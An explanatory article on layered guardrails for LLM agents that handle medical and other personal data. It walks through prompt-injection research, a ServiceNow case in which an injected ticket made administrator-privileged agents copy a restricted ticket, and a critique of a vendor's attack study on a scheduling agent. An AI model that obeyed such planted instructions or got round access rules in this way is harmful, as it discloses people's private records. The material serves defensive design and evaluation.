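# Layered guardrails for LLM agents that handle sensitive personal data

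## How can an agent that reads personal data be made to disclose it?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text, and on its own it can only write. An agent is an LLM that also calls tools, such as a database query or an email function, to carry out a task in several steps. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) defines agents as systems that take input from users or outside sources, plan over several steps, call tools or run code, and update a memory or state from the results.

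Hospitals, shops and employers can connect agents to their records so that people can ask about an appointment, an order or a payslip in ordinary language. This creates a risk of disclosure, which here means personal data reaching someone not entitled to it. Operators respond with guardrails, which are controls outside the model's training that block, alter or limit what the agent reads, does or says. A guardrail's position between the request and the reply largely determines what it can stop.

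### One request from message to reply

Suppose a patient logs in to a clinic's scheduling agent and asks when her next appointment is. The clinic's software combines the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the tools, the earlier conversation and her new message into one long text. This text goes into the context window, which holds the text the model can take into account when it produces its next words.

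The model cannot open the database itself. It writes a short structured passage that names a tool, in this case an appointment lookup, and fills in the details the tool needs. Ordinary software reads that passage and runs the tool, which sends the database a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving and changing data in relational databases:

`SELECT date, time, doctor FROM appointments WHERE patient_id = 4711`

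The database returns the matching rows. The software adds them to the context window below the patient's question, and the model runs again on the longer text. The model may then call another tool. Otherwise it writes a reply with the day, the time and the doctor's name, which the software sends to the patient.

The database doesn't receive the identity of the person who typed the question unless the software passes it on. If the lookup tool logs in with an account that can read the whole appointments table, the database will return rows for any patient number it receives.

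SQL injection is an older weakness that arises at this same step. Many web programs built their queries by pasting a visitor's text straight into the SQL statement. A visitor could then type characters that ended the intended value and added a further command, which the database executed. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the statement with a blank in it and supplies the value separately, so the database engine never interprets the value as a command. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites.

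A parameterised query would protect the clinic against a hostile SQL statement, but not against a well-formed query for the wrong patient. If the model chooses the patient number, anyone who can get it to write a different number can run a valid query and get a correct answer about another patient.

### Instructions and data in one text

Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types it to the agent, and indirect if it sits in content the agent reads, such as a referral letter or the free-text note on a booking. The programmer Simon Willison named it after SQL injection in 2022, because both mix trusted and untrusted material.

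David C considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection. A database engine processes commands and values differently, and parameterised queries enforce that difference. A language model processes everything in its context window as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one, so there is no such difference to enforce. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they did SQL injection.

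Chat software wraps each stretch of text in tags that give its role, such as system, user or tool. Developers train models to rank the operator's instructions above the user's and to treat tool output only as information. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined how these tags affect a model's internal activations. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read those activations, on identical web text wrapped in five different role tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied the probes to an ordinary conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The probes gave passages from the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as user text, so the style of the passages affected the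 result more than their tags did.

Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, the success rate rose with the role confusion that the probes measured, from 2% at the lowest level to 70% at the highest. This is a correlation, but Ye and colleagues also ran a causal test on attack texts that imitated a trusted role. When they rewrote those texts to keep the argument but drop the imitated style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

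Current models resist many attacks. In a separate test of 100 attacks by the same group, standard injections succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where they reached 26%. Ye and colleagues attribute such resistance to familiarity with known attack patterns. If they are right, it will be weakest against new wording, which attackers can write.

An instruction's position matters as well as its style. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models instructions that no single reply could satisfy together, and used code to score almost 1.9 million replies. When the operator's instruction came first and a conflicting one came later, the Qwen models followed the operator's in fewer than half of the conflicts in all 24 of their configurations. The gpt-oss models followed it in most of the conflicts in which the model acted.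 By the researchers' keyword count, at most 2.92% of replies flagged or hedged the conflict. Most of the conflicts were over harmless matters, such as how to capitalise a field name, and the study did not cover the leading commercial models. It is evidence that an operator cannot rely on a rule's place in the system prompt to give it priority, but it does not show how often an attacker would succeed.

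*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practice that does not create a hard security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) classes most current separation methods as best-effort heuristics.

### Borrowed credentials

An attacker who can steer the model can use anything the agent has access to. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone with fewer privileges gets it to use its own privileges on his behalf. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call. For the clinic, that means an outsider with no password could read the appointments table if his text reached the model and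 he could receive the results.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an agent is dangerous when it has access to private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate externally. Such an agent can read an attacker's text, fetch the data and send it to the attacker. The data can leave by email, but also through a web request, an image loaded from an outside address or a link the user clicks. Willison lists 17 reports of such attacks on commercial products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the outgoing channel, which left the model as vulnerable to injected instructions as before.

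These conditions describe theft by an outsider. Someone who is allowed to use the agent needs only one of them, the agent's access to private data. For example, a patient with a valid login might ask the clinic's agent for her neighbour's appointments, or a receptionist might ask for a colleague's test results and give a plausible reason. Neither needs planted content, because the person asking supplies the text herself (one could count her message as untrusted content, but it arrives through the channel that the operator built for it). The agent's ordinary reply delivers the data without an outside connection, so removing the agent's web access and email doesn't prevent this kind of disclosure. The message can be a polite question, with no trick in it, that the agent should have declined. Whether the agent discloses the data depends on whether any step between the request and the reply checks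 what this person is entitled to see.

### What the law treats as sensitive

Entitlement is partly a matter of law. In the United States, the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) sets a "minimum necessary" standard. The Department of Health and Human Services explains in *Minimum Necessary Requirement* that healthcare providers and other covered bodies must take reasonable steps to limit the health information they use, disclose or request to what the purpose requires. Exceptions include treatment and disclosure to the patient. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing special categories of data except in limited circumstances. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Special Category Data*, lists these as data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs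 and trade union membership, genetic and biometric data used to identify a person, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. Article 25 of the GDPR, *Data protection by design and by default*, requires the organisation in control of the data to ensure that by default it processes only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose.

A salary or a home address is not on the Article 9 list, but it is personal data, so Article 25 covers it. A lookup tool that returns a patient's whole file to answer a question about an appointment time fits badly with Article 25, even if the extra data never leaves the clinic. Article 9 may change. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), EU member states have backed an exception for sensitive data used to develop and operate AI systems, but only as a position for negotiations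 with the European Parliament.

### The ServiceNow case

ServiceNow sells a platform that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal records, and its Now Assist feature adds agents that can read and act on them. Aaron Costello, then a research chief at the security company AppOmni, found that one employee's ticket could make those agents misuse another employee's ticket. The Hacker News (2025) reported the finding in November.

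The weakness lay in how the agents cooperate. An agent that cannot finish a task alone can pass work to others through the Orchestrator, a component that searches for a suitable agent. Three settings permit this, and all were on by default: the underlying model supported agent discovery, the platform grouped agents on the same channel into one team, and it marked each published agent as discoverable. Costello reports that many administrators did not know the components behind this existed.

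For his test, he put two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents on a channel that only an administrator could use. One read incident tickets and summarised them for categorisation. The other could read, create and update records in many related tables. He created a low-privileged user who could file tickets but could not open anyone else's. As this user, he filed a ticket with an indirect prompt injection in its description. The injection instructed any agent that read the ticket to copy the contents of a restricted ticket into this one, and to enlist other agents if it could not do so alone.

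The attack took effect only when the administrator used the agents on the new ticket. The agents then copied the text of the restricted ticket into the new one, where the attacker, a low-privileged user, could read it. The platform's access rules still blocked the attacker from opening the restricted ticket directly, but they did not stop the agents. By default, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the person who starts the interaction, in this case the administrator. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout.

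All of Willison's conditions were present, though the way out was unusual. The data did not have to leave the platform, because the agent could write it to a field that the attacker could read. In other tests, Costello used the same approach to give a user the administrator role and, where email was enabled, to send record contents out of the system.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* adds that the company emailed customers about the risk but left the feature on by default, whereas Costello wanted it to be opt-in. He advises operators to require human approval for tools that change records or send email, and to split agents into small teams so that a harmless agent cannot recruit a powerful one. AppOmni sells a monitoring product for this problem, so it benefits if the problem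 looks serious. Costello arranged the setting for the test, and the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of deployed agents hosted at MIT, classifies it as risk research, not an incident.

David C relays a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This arrangement broke that rule. Had it been followed, an agent reading the low-privileged user's ticket could have opened only what that user could open.

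### Where each guardrail stands

The clinic's request passes several points at which an operator can intervene.

| Point on the path | Guardrail | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A message arrives, or a tool returns text | Input filter | Text, before the model reads it |
| The model names a tool and fills in the details | Limits on tools, such as human approval or least privilege (only the access the present task needs) | The action, before software carries it out |
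| The query reaches the database | Access rules, including row-level security, which limits every query to the rows the current user may see | The rows that come back |
| Data from one tool is about to enter another | Limits on data flow | Where the data may go next |
| The model has written a reply or an email | Output filter | Text, before it reaches its recipient |

David C puts more weight on fixed rules that limit what the system can do than on trying to keep malicious text away from the model. Of the 85 papers Hossain and colleagues reviewed, however, 66% dealt with weaknesses in the agent's inputs, such as prompt injection, and 4.7% with weaknesses in its actions.

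Tests of guardrails usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that the test's judge counts as successful. This may differ from the share that led to disclosure. Vendors tend to advertise the share of attacks stopped, and Willison remarks that catching 95% of attacks would be a failing grade in web application security. The false block rate is the share of legitimate requests that a guardrail refuses. An agent that refused every message would have an ASR of zero, but it would also refuse legitimate requests, such as a patient asking when her appointment is.

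## What did a test of a medical scheduling agent show, layer by layer?

Enkrypt AI's *Securing Healthcare AI Agents* (2025) is a case study of a medical scheduling agent much like the clinic's. The company attacked three versions of the agent, each with more protection than the last, and reported that attacks succeeded 98.3%, 80% and 5% of the time. Enkrypt AI sells guardrails and red-team tests for agents, and the best-protected version runs on the company's own product. No independent group appears to have checked the figures.

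Outside checks of such products are hard to arrange. *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* identified 13 LLM security tools but evaluated only seven, because owners of proprietary models did not take part. Enkrypt AI rated its own guardrails the most comprehensive in a comparison it ran itself. The scheduler study is still useful because the company ran the same attacks against every version and counted leaks of health data separately from successful attacks.

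### Three versions of one scheduler

The agent, which Enkrypt AI calls ABC Ltd., books appointments through conversation. It runs on LangGraph, a framework for structuring an agent's work as a graph of steps. One step interprets the request, another queries the database, a third books the appointment and the last writes the reply. The database holds only synthetic records, covering more than 100 patients, 20 doctors and 200 appointments.

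Enkrypt AI uses "guardrails" only for controls around the model. Database controls are also guardrails in the wider sense, so "base", "database" and "full" are clearer names for the versions.

The base version has no security controls. If a message contains a word such as SELECT, UPDATE or DELETE, the software executes the whole message as SQL. If it contains "ssn" or "social security", the software fetches every patient's Social Security number (SSN). The reply prompt then tells the model to show every relevant detail, including SSNs, medical conditions and insurance information, and to hide nothing.

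The database version checks each query before running it. It rejects any query that contains a dangerous command, such as DROP, and accepts only queries that contain one of six approved phrases. The approved phrases let the agent look up the ID and name of a patient or doctor, read the appointments table, add patients, and add or change appointments. The database version also uses parameterised queries and keeps a log.

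The full version keeps the database controls and adds filters to the agent's input and output. The input filter screens the user's message for prompt injection, toxic language, personal data, hate speech and jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safety training). If the filter finds a problem, the agent refuses the request. Otherwise the agent handles it, and the output filter screens the reply for personal and health data. Enkrypt AI also added role-based access control, which grants permissions by role, such as receptionist or doctor, and a new prompt with six security rules.

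### The attacks and the results

Enkrypt AI wrote 60 attacks, ten in each of six categories:

- data exposure, meaning direct requests for sensitive information
- SQL injection
- prompt injection
- privacy violations, such as asking which patients have a certain condition
- access control, meaning attempts to obtain system credentials or settings
- social engineering, such as posing as a hospital director or claiming an emergency

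It ran every attack against every version, 180 tests in all.

| Result | Base | Database | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks scored as successful | 59 of 60 (98.3%) | 48 of 60 (80%) | 3 of 60 (5%) |
| SQL injection | 9 or 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Prompt injection | 9 or 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Social engineering | 9 or 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Privacy violations | 9 or 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
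| Data exposure and access control together | 19 or 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Responses that leaked health data | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| Added latency | – | – | about 0.5 seconds (24%) |

Some of the category counts are calculated from Enkrypt AI's statements. In the full version, for example, three attacks succeeded. Enkrypt AI reports that no attack succeeded in data exposure, privacy or access control, and that at most 10% succeeded in any category, so the other three categories had exactly one success each.

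All the categories describe things a user might type to the agent. None covers indirect prompt injection, the method used in the ServiceNow attack, in which an attacker plants text for the agent to read. The input filter in the published code screens only the user's message, so malicious instructions in a note stored with a booking could reach the model unscreened. The results therefore give little evidence about how the guardrails would handle this kind of attack.

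The attacks also appear to be static, meaning that their writers did not revise them to get past the guardrails. A fixed set of attacks can understate what an attacker could achieve by adapting to a defence, which is the concern behind generated benchmarks such as *AutoDojo* (2026).

### Eleven fewer successes, 22 fewer leaks

The database controls reduced successful attacks from 59 to 48, a fall of 19%, and leaks from 23 to one, a fall of 96%. Enkrypt AI concludes that database security "helped only marginally", which is true of the attack success rate. For a clinic that mainly wants to prevent disclosure, the number of leaks matters more, and everything the company added later removed only the one remaining leak.

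Enkrypt AI nevertheless lists "Output filtering matters most" among its lessons, reasoning that only output screening eliminated leaks completely. The full version had no leaks, but the database version had only one, even without an output filter.

The list of approved queries may explain why. A query on the patients table could return only an ID and a name, so SSNs, medical conditions and phone numbers should have stayed in the database regardless of the model's request. Enkrypt AI does not offer this explanation and credits the database controls mainly with stopping SQL injection. If this explanation is right, the most effective control against leaks was a limit on which columns the agent could read, a simple form of least privilege.

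In the database version, 47 attacks counted as successful without leaking health data. Enkrypt AI never defines success, so it is unclear what these attacks achieved. Some may have been serious, such as getting the agent to reveal its settings or accept a false identity. Others may only have produced a compliant reply with nothing sensitive in it.

The 80% also depends on the mix of attacks. Outside SQL injection, 48 of 50 attacks succeeded against the database version. If SQL injection had made up half of the test instead of a sixth, the ASR would have been 48% with the same controls. If Enkrypt AI had left out SQL injection, the ASR would have been 96%. The US standards agency NIST advises evaluators to analyse attack performance on specific tasks as well as in aggregate.

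The leak count measures disclosure more directly, but it is also crude. One reply from the base version exposed 100 SSNs and apparently counts as a single leak. Elsewhere on the page, Enkrypt AI describes the 23 leaks as 23 records, which cannot be right if one reply held 100 SSNs. The company also calls the leaks "critical", so it is unclear whether it counted smaller disclosures, such as another patient's name.

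### A baseline with instructions to disclose

The base version's 98.3% is a poor measure of how easily an attacker can manipulate a language model, because ordinary code fetched the SSNs whenever a message mentioned them, and the prompt then instructed the model to display them. A patient who asked whether the clinic had her SSN on file could have received everyone's. If she had written "please update my phone number", the system would have run her sentence as SQL and produced an error.

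Enkrypt AI presents this version as typical of prototypes and openly uses it as a vulnerable baseline. That is a reasonable way to demonstrate a danger but a poor starting point for measuring how much guardrails help, because part of any improvement comes from removing the instruction to disclose. The company lists only database changes for the database version, so the old reply prompt probably remained there too. The fall from 80% to 5% would then include the effect of replacing a prompt that required disclosure with one that forbade it.

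The same problem undermines Enkrypt AI's claim that warnings such as "never reveal SSNs" were easy to bypass and that prompt engineering alone is not security. The base version's published prompt contains no such warning, and the full version combines its warnings with filters. To test the claim, Enkrypt AI would have needed a version with the careful prompt and no other new control. The claim may well be true, and David C's argument about instructions and data gives a reason to expect it.

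### Query validation without a check on the patient

The database controls checked the form of a query, not who was asking. To be approved, a query on the appointments table must contain a WHERE clause, which selects rows, but the published check does not restrict which rows it selects. In the earlier example, patient 4711 asked for her own appointments. If she had asked for patient 4712's appointments, a query for them would pass the same check.

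Parameterised queries don't stop a valid query for the wrong patient, and the published function doesn't require them. It passes values separately from the query text if the calling code provides them, and otherwise runs the query text unchanged.

Based on its test of the database version, Enkrypt AI argues that traditional controls, including access control, assume that humans write the SQL and that software behaves predictably, and that agents break both assumptions. The test supports a narrower claim, that checking the form of queries stopped all ten SQL injection attacks but few of the others. The published database version did not include row-level security, so the 80% is not an estimate of what attackers can do against a database that has it.

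### Several changes at once, and perhaps a different model

Between the database version and the full version, Enkrypt AI added an input filter, an output filter, role-based access control and a new prompt. Any of these could have stopped a given attack. The input filter may have refused most of the 60 messages before the model saw them, leaving few responses for the output filter to check. The new prompt may also have stopped many of the attacks. The published results do not separate these effects. Separating them would require testing more versions, changing one control at a time. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of parts of its own defence, both singly and together.

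The language model may have changed as well. Enkrypt AI describes the agent as using GPT-4o, but the code for the full version calls GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model. Perhaps all three versions used the same model and the description is out of date. If the base version did use GPT-4o, the comparison mixes the effect of the guardrails with that of the model.

The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini could be large. GPT-4o mini was the first model to use OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, a method meant to help a model resist prompt injection, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024). Li and colleagues tested both models without any defence on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the content a simulated agent reads. The attacks succeeded 51.7% of the time against GPT-4o and 30.7% against GPT-4o mini. Those attacks were indirect and Enkrypt AI's were direct, so the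 gap of 21 percentage points can't be applied to the scheduler. It does show that changing the model alone can change an ASR by an amount that a reader might credit to a guardrail.

### The missing test of ordinary requests

Enkrypt AI reports that the full version added about half a second per request, but gives no false block rate. Without a test on ordinary patient requests, we can't tell whether the 5% came from an overcautious filter.

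A scheduler is especially likely to have this problem because booking an appointment involves personal data. The agent asks for a patient's name, phone number and email address, but the input filter screens messages for personal data. When a patient asks about her own appointment, the reply contains health information, which the output filter screens for. A filter that checks only the text cannot determine whether the details belong to the person reading them. Enkrypt AI may have tuned its filters to allow for this, but it publishes no results that would show whether it did.

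The code includes a simple backup filter that runs when the company's main service is unavailable. It blocks any text that contains a listed phrase, such as "insurance details", "contact details" or "show me all". It would stop a patient who wanted to correct her insurance details, and it would stop one who reported a hacking cough because "hack" is on the list. The backup probably played no part in the reported results, but it shows how a filter can perform well against attacks and still block ordinary requests from patients.

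Other researchers also report the effect of false alarms. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that its complete defence wrongly flagged 5.7% of legitimate retrievals, or about one in 18, and that the protected system kept 94.3% of its task performance. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) compares attack success rates after setting each filter's threshold so that false alarms reduce the agent's usefulness by 3%. This prevents a filter from gaining an advantage simply by blocking more.

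The latency figure is similarly incomplete. Enkrypt AI notes that blocking a malicious request can save time because the agent skips its calls to the model. If the company averaged over the 60 attacks, most of which the full version stopped, the filters might delay an ordinary patient by more than the extra half second. A switch to GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI promotes for its low latency, could also have hidden some of the delay the filters added.

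### Three successes that the company does not count

Enkrypt AI gives three different figures for how well the full version blocked attacks. It claims 90% prevention in its summary but reports an ASR of 5% in its results, which implies 95%. The 90% may come from the results by category, where no ASR was above 10%. The company also calls the 5% misleading, because its testers could not extract health data or manipulate the system in the three cases behind it, and says they failed to breach the security boundary in all 60 attempts.

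That explanation may be correct, but Enkrypt AI applies it only to the full version. If an attack that extracts nothing is not a real success, many of the 48 successes against the database version may not be real either. If we count only leaks of health data, and assume that each came from a separate attack, the success rates for the three versions would be 38%, 1.7% and 0%, and the database controls would account for nearly all of the improvement. These rates leave out other kinds of harm, but an evaluator comparing the versions has to use the same definition of success for all of them.

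The single SQL injection success against the full version is another sign of loose scoring. The database controls had stopped all ten of those attacks, and adding filters in front of them should not let one through. Chance could explain the success, since a model can answer the same message differently on different runs and ten attacks are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. So could a change of model or an inconsistent judge. NIST suggests testing attacks over multiple attempts, which would help identify chance results.

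Enkrypt AI also says that the full version is 19 times better than database security alone, but the rates it reports, 80% and 5%, give a factor of 16. The figure of 19 roughly matches the comparison with the base version. Enkrypt AI claims full HIPAA compliance, a 95% reduction in scheduling errors and capacity for ten times as many appointments, but the test of 60 attacks didn't measure any of these.

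### Findings that do not depend on the exact rates

The study still shows how an agent can disclose a whole table of records in one reply. The base version had unrestricted access to the data and no check on the person asking, and a single message produced 100 SSNs. That case establishes the danger, regardless of how Enkrypt AI scored the rest. It is weaker evidence of how often deployed agents fail, because few operators would knowingly instruct an agent to hide nothing.

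The results for SQL injection are also broadly credible. Query checks are an established defence against hostile SQL, but they could not recognise a false claim of authority. An operator who has secured the database against SQL injection should not assume that the agent will refuse an impostor.

After Enkrypt AI restricted the queries that the agent could run, leaks almost disappeared, even though the testers still scored 80% of attacks as successful. This may be the most useful result for an operator, though the company plays it down. The study cannot prove that the limit on columns caused the drop, but a model cannot disclose a number that the database never returns to it, however the attack is worded. The appointments table had no such column limit, and the published check would have let the agent read any patient's row.

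## What can the database enforce?

When the clinic's agent sends a query, the database's access rules determine which rows and columns it returns. The same rules apply whether a programmer, a careful model or a manipulated one wrote the query, so an attacker gains no extra access by persuading the model. The rules depend on the database identifying the requester, and they have no effect on data that has already left it.

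### What happens to one query

Suppose an attacker has talked the agent into fetching everything it can, and the model writes:

`SELECT * FROM patients`

The asterisk requests every column. There is no WHERE clause, so the query covers every row.

Parameterised queries don't stop a model that writes its own query from requesting a whole table, because that query is a valid command with no values to separate from it. They help more if a developer writes the query and the model supplies only the patient number. The model then can't request the whole table, though it can still supply the wrong number.

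An allow-list lets through only approved kinds of query. A list that contained only lookups by patient number would reject this query. The protection depends on how strictly the software compares queries with the list. In Enkrypt AI's scheduler, a query could pass by containing an approved phrase. The strictest version doesn't let the model write SQL at all. In the hosting company centron's tutorial, *How to Build Secure Intent-Driven Natural Language Data Interfaces*, the model only names a tool and fills in the details. Backend code then checks the user's permissions and runs a query that a developer wrote in advance. Users can ask only what the available tools can answer, singly or in combination.

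With a read-only account, the query would still return the whole table, because it only reads. The account does prevent the agent from changing records, which can also help prevent disclosure. In the ServiceNow case, the data leaked when an agent wrote it into a ticket that the attacker could open.

Column permissions work differently, because the database rejects a query that includes a forbidden column instead of leaving that column out. *Row Security Policies*, part of the manual for the widely used open-source database PostgreSQL, gives the example of a table of user accounts. Alice, an ordinary user, may read all nine columns except the one that holds password hashes. Her request for the whole table fails, but she can get the permitted columns by listing only those. The agent's query would fail in the same way if a single column of the patients table were off limits, and the model could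 then try again with fewer columns.

Masking is less restrictive than withholding a column. The database returns the column but replaces some or all of each value, for example showing only the last two digits of a phone number. An agent could use those digits to confirm a number with a patient without receiving the rest.

A view is a stored query that behaves like a table. The operator can define a view with names and appointment times but no diagnoses, and give the agent's account read access to the view but not to the table underneath. The query above would then fail, and the same query on the view would return only the view's columns. A view can also restrict rows. A fixed restriction, such as "patients of the north branch", is easy to write, but to show each patient only her own row, the database needs the identity of the patient making the request.

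### A patient who requests every row

Row-level security attaches that restriction to the table itself. According to Microsoft's *Row-level security*, the database applies it on every attempt to reach the data, whichever part of the system the attempt comes from. In PostgreSQL, a small version for the clinic could look like this:

```sql
CREATE TABLE patients (
  patient_id  int PRIMARY KEY,
  login       text,
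  name        text,
  diagnosis   text
);

INSERT INTO patients VALUES
  (4711, 'patient_4711', 'Ana Ruiz',   'asthma'),
  (4712, 'patient_4712', 'Ben Cole',   'diabetes'),
  (4713, 'patient_4713', 'Cleo Marsh', 'migraine');

CREATE ROLE patient_4711 LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON patients TO patient_4711;

ALTER TABLE patients ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_row ON patients
  FOR SELECT
  USING (login = current_user);
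```

The GRANT line lets Ana's account read the table. The last statement is the policy, and `current_user` is the name of the database account that is running the query. Ana logs in to the clinic's website, and the software connects to the database as `patient_4711`. She then convinces the agent that she is the clinic's director, and the model writes `SELECT * FROM patients`. The database returns this:

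```
 patient_id |    login     |   name   | diagnosis
------------+--------------+----------+-----------
       4711 | patient_4711 | Ana Ruiz | asthma
(1 row)
```

The database checked each of the three rows against the policy, and only one satisfied it. If the model had queried patient 4712 by number, the result would have been empty, because no row satisfies both the query and the policy. Ana received only her own record even though the manipulation worked on the model, and a test that scored the model's compliance might count the attack as a success.

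PostgreSQL checks the policy before it runs any condition from the user's query, because a hostile function in the query could otherwise copy values from forbidden rows to somewhere the attacker can read. The only exceptions are functions marked as leakproof.

Once row security is on, a table with no policy returns no rows. Adding policies is riskier, because PostgreSQL by default combines them with OR. Suppose a developer adds a second policy with the condition `true` so that the clinic's receptionists can see every row. If the developer forgets to name the receptionists' role, the policy applies to every account, and Ana can read the whole table.

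The database also filters rows without returning a warning. If the model runs a query to count the clinic's patients, the database counts only the rows Ana may see and returns 1. The agent may then tell her that she is the clinic's only patient. PostgreSQL has a setting that raises an error whenever a policy would have removed rows, and its manual recommends this setting for backups.

### Whose identity the database checks

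The example gave each patient a database account, but few operators would want to manage thousands of accounts. Most applications connect through one shared account and reuse a pool of open connections across requests. `current_user` is then the same for everyone, so the application needs another way to tell the database who is making each request.

SQL Server's session context is a set of labelled values attached to a connection. Microsoft's *Limiting access to data using row level security* (2016) recommends it for applications whose users share one database login. The application writes the user's identity into the session context, and the row-level security policy reads it from there.

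A pooled connection can carry one user's identity into another user's request. The application might serve Ana, return the connection to the pool and then reuse it for Ben. If it fails to set Ben's identity, the policy still uses Ana's, and an innocent request from Ben for his own record returns hers. Microsoft's Data API builder, which puts a web interface in front of a database, avoids this by setting the identity values on every request before the query runs.

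The model must also be unable to change the identity. In Microsoft's example for Data API builder, the command that sets the identity allows it to be changed later on the same connection. That is reasonable when the tool builds the queries itself, but it would be dangerous if a model could send arbitrary SQL, because the model could change the identity and then read another patient's row. SQL Server can lock the value to prevent this. A common PostgreSQL pattern, which appears in Bytebase's *Postgres Row Level Security (RLS)*, reads the identity from an application setting. Its default identity of zero is sensible, because it should match no one's data if the application fails to set a value. But an ordinary PostgreSQL session can change such a setting itself, so the pattern is safe only if something else stops the model's SQL from doing so.

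Google designed parameterized secure views, a feature of its AlloyDB database, for queries that a model has written. Google Cloud's *Parameterized secure views overview* gives the example of an airline passenger who asks where her bag is. The agent queries a view that lists each bag's number, its location and a time. The view's definition has a parameter for the customer's number, and the view returns only the rows that match that number.

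The application passes the model's query and the customer number to the database separately. The model can write any query, but the customer number comes from the login. All customers can share one database account because that account has permission to read the view but not the table. The database also further restricts these queries to stop them from bypassing the view.

This arrangement fails if the developer lets the model supply the number, which would bring back the clinic's original problem. Google's *alloydb-ai-nl Tool*, a guide to connecting agents to the feature, strongly recommends using parameters that the model can't see. These pages describe Google's own product and report no independent test of the mechanism, but it is simple enough for an operator to test. Google Cloud's *Secure and control access to application data using parameterized secure views* tells the developer to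 log in with the application's account and confirm that the database refuses a direct query on the table.

Such a test should use the agent's own account, because some accounts are exempt from row-level security. In PostgreSQL, superusers and accounts with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute bypass every policy, and a table's owner normally bypasses the policies on that table. An application owns the tables it creates, so if a developer connects the agent through the application's usual account, even a correct policy gives no protection. The command `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY` applies the policies to the owner, but not to superusers. Bytebase implies that it applies them to superusers too, which contradicts PostgreSQL's manual. Giving the agent a separate account that owns nothing and can read only what the agent needs avoids the problem.

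Views can also bypass row-level security. An ordinary view often reads the underlying table with the rights of the view's owner, and Google Cloud notes that a table's policies may not apply through a view without extra configuration. If an operator sets up row-level security on the patients table and then gives the agent a view of that table, the agent may be able to read rows the policies were meant to hide.

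### Rules in the prompt instead of the database

An operator could instead put the access rules in the model's instructions. Two research groups have measured how well models follow such rules in text-to-SQL, which means turning a question in ordinary language into a database query. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) describes the main benchmarks. Spider has 10,181 questions over 200 databases, and BIRD has 12,751 question-and-query pairs over 95 larger and messier ones. Neither benchmark restricts what the user may see.

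*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) added users with limited rights to existing text-to-SQL benchmarks. It used 53 databases from Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench, the last of which also includes commands that change data. A language model proposed job roles for each database and listed the columns each role could use. At least three of four annotators had to approve each role. A program then checked which columns the correct query for each question needs to determine whether a given role may ask it. This produced 21,502 question-role pairs. Each tested model received the database's structure, the role's permissions and the question, and had to write a permitted query or refuse.

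The violation rate is the share of all requests in which the model wrote a query that used something forbidden, or wrote any query when it should have refused.

| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 2.1% | 8.8% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.6% | 12.7% | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.3% |
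| GPT-4o-mini | 17.0% | 29.7% | 25.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, coder | 33.6% | 49.9% | 45.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.1% | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 36.9% | 56.2% | 59.4% |
| Snowflake R1 7B | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 49.7% | 65.9% | 73.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.2% | 66.4% | 72.9% |
| Llama 3 SQLCoder 8B | 50.4% | 66.2% | not reported |

The roles forbid about half of the requests on Spider, two-thirds on BIRD and three-quarters on LiveSQLBench. A model that never refused would therefore score close to the figures at the bottom of the table, and the smallest models almost never refused. The better models also look worse when their results are taken as a share of forbidden requests alone. GPT-5's 10.5% on BIRD is a share of all requests, and its share of the forbidden ones could be as high as one in six.

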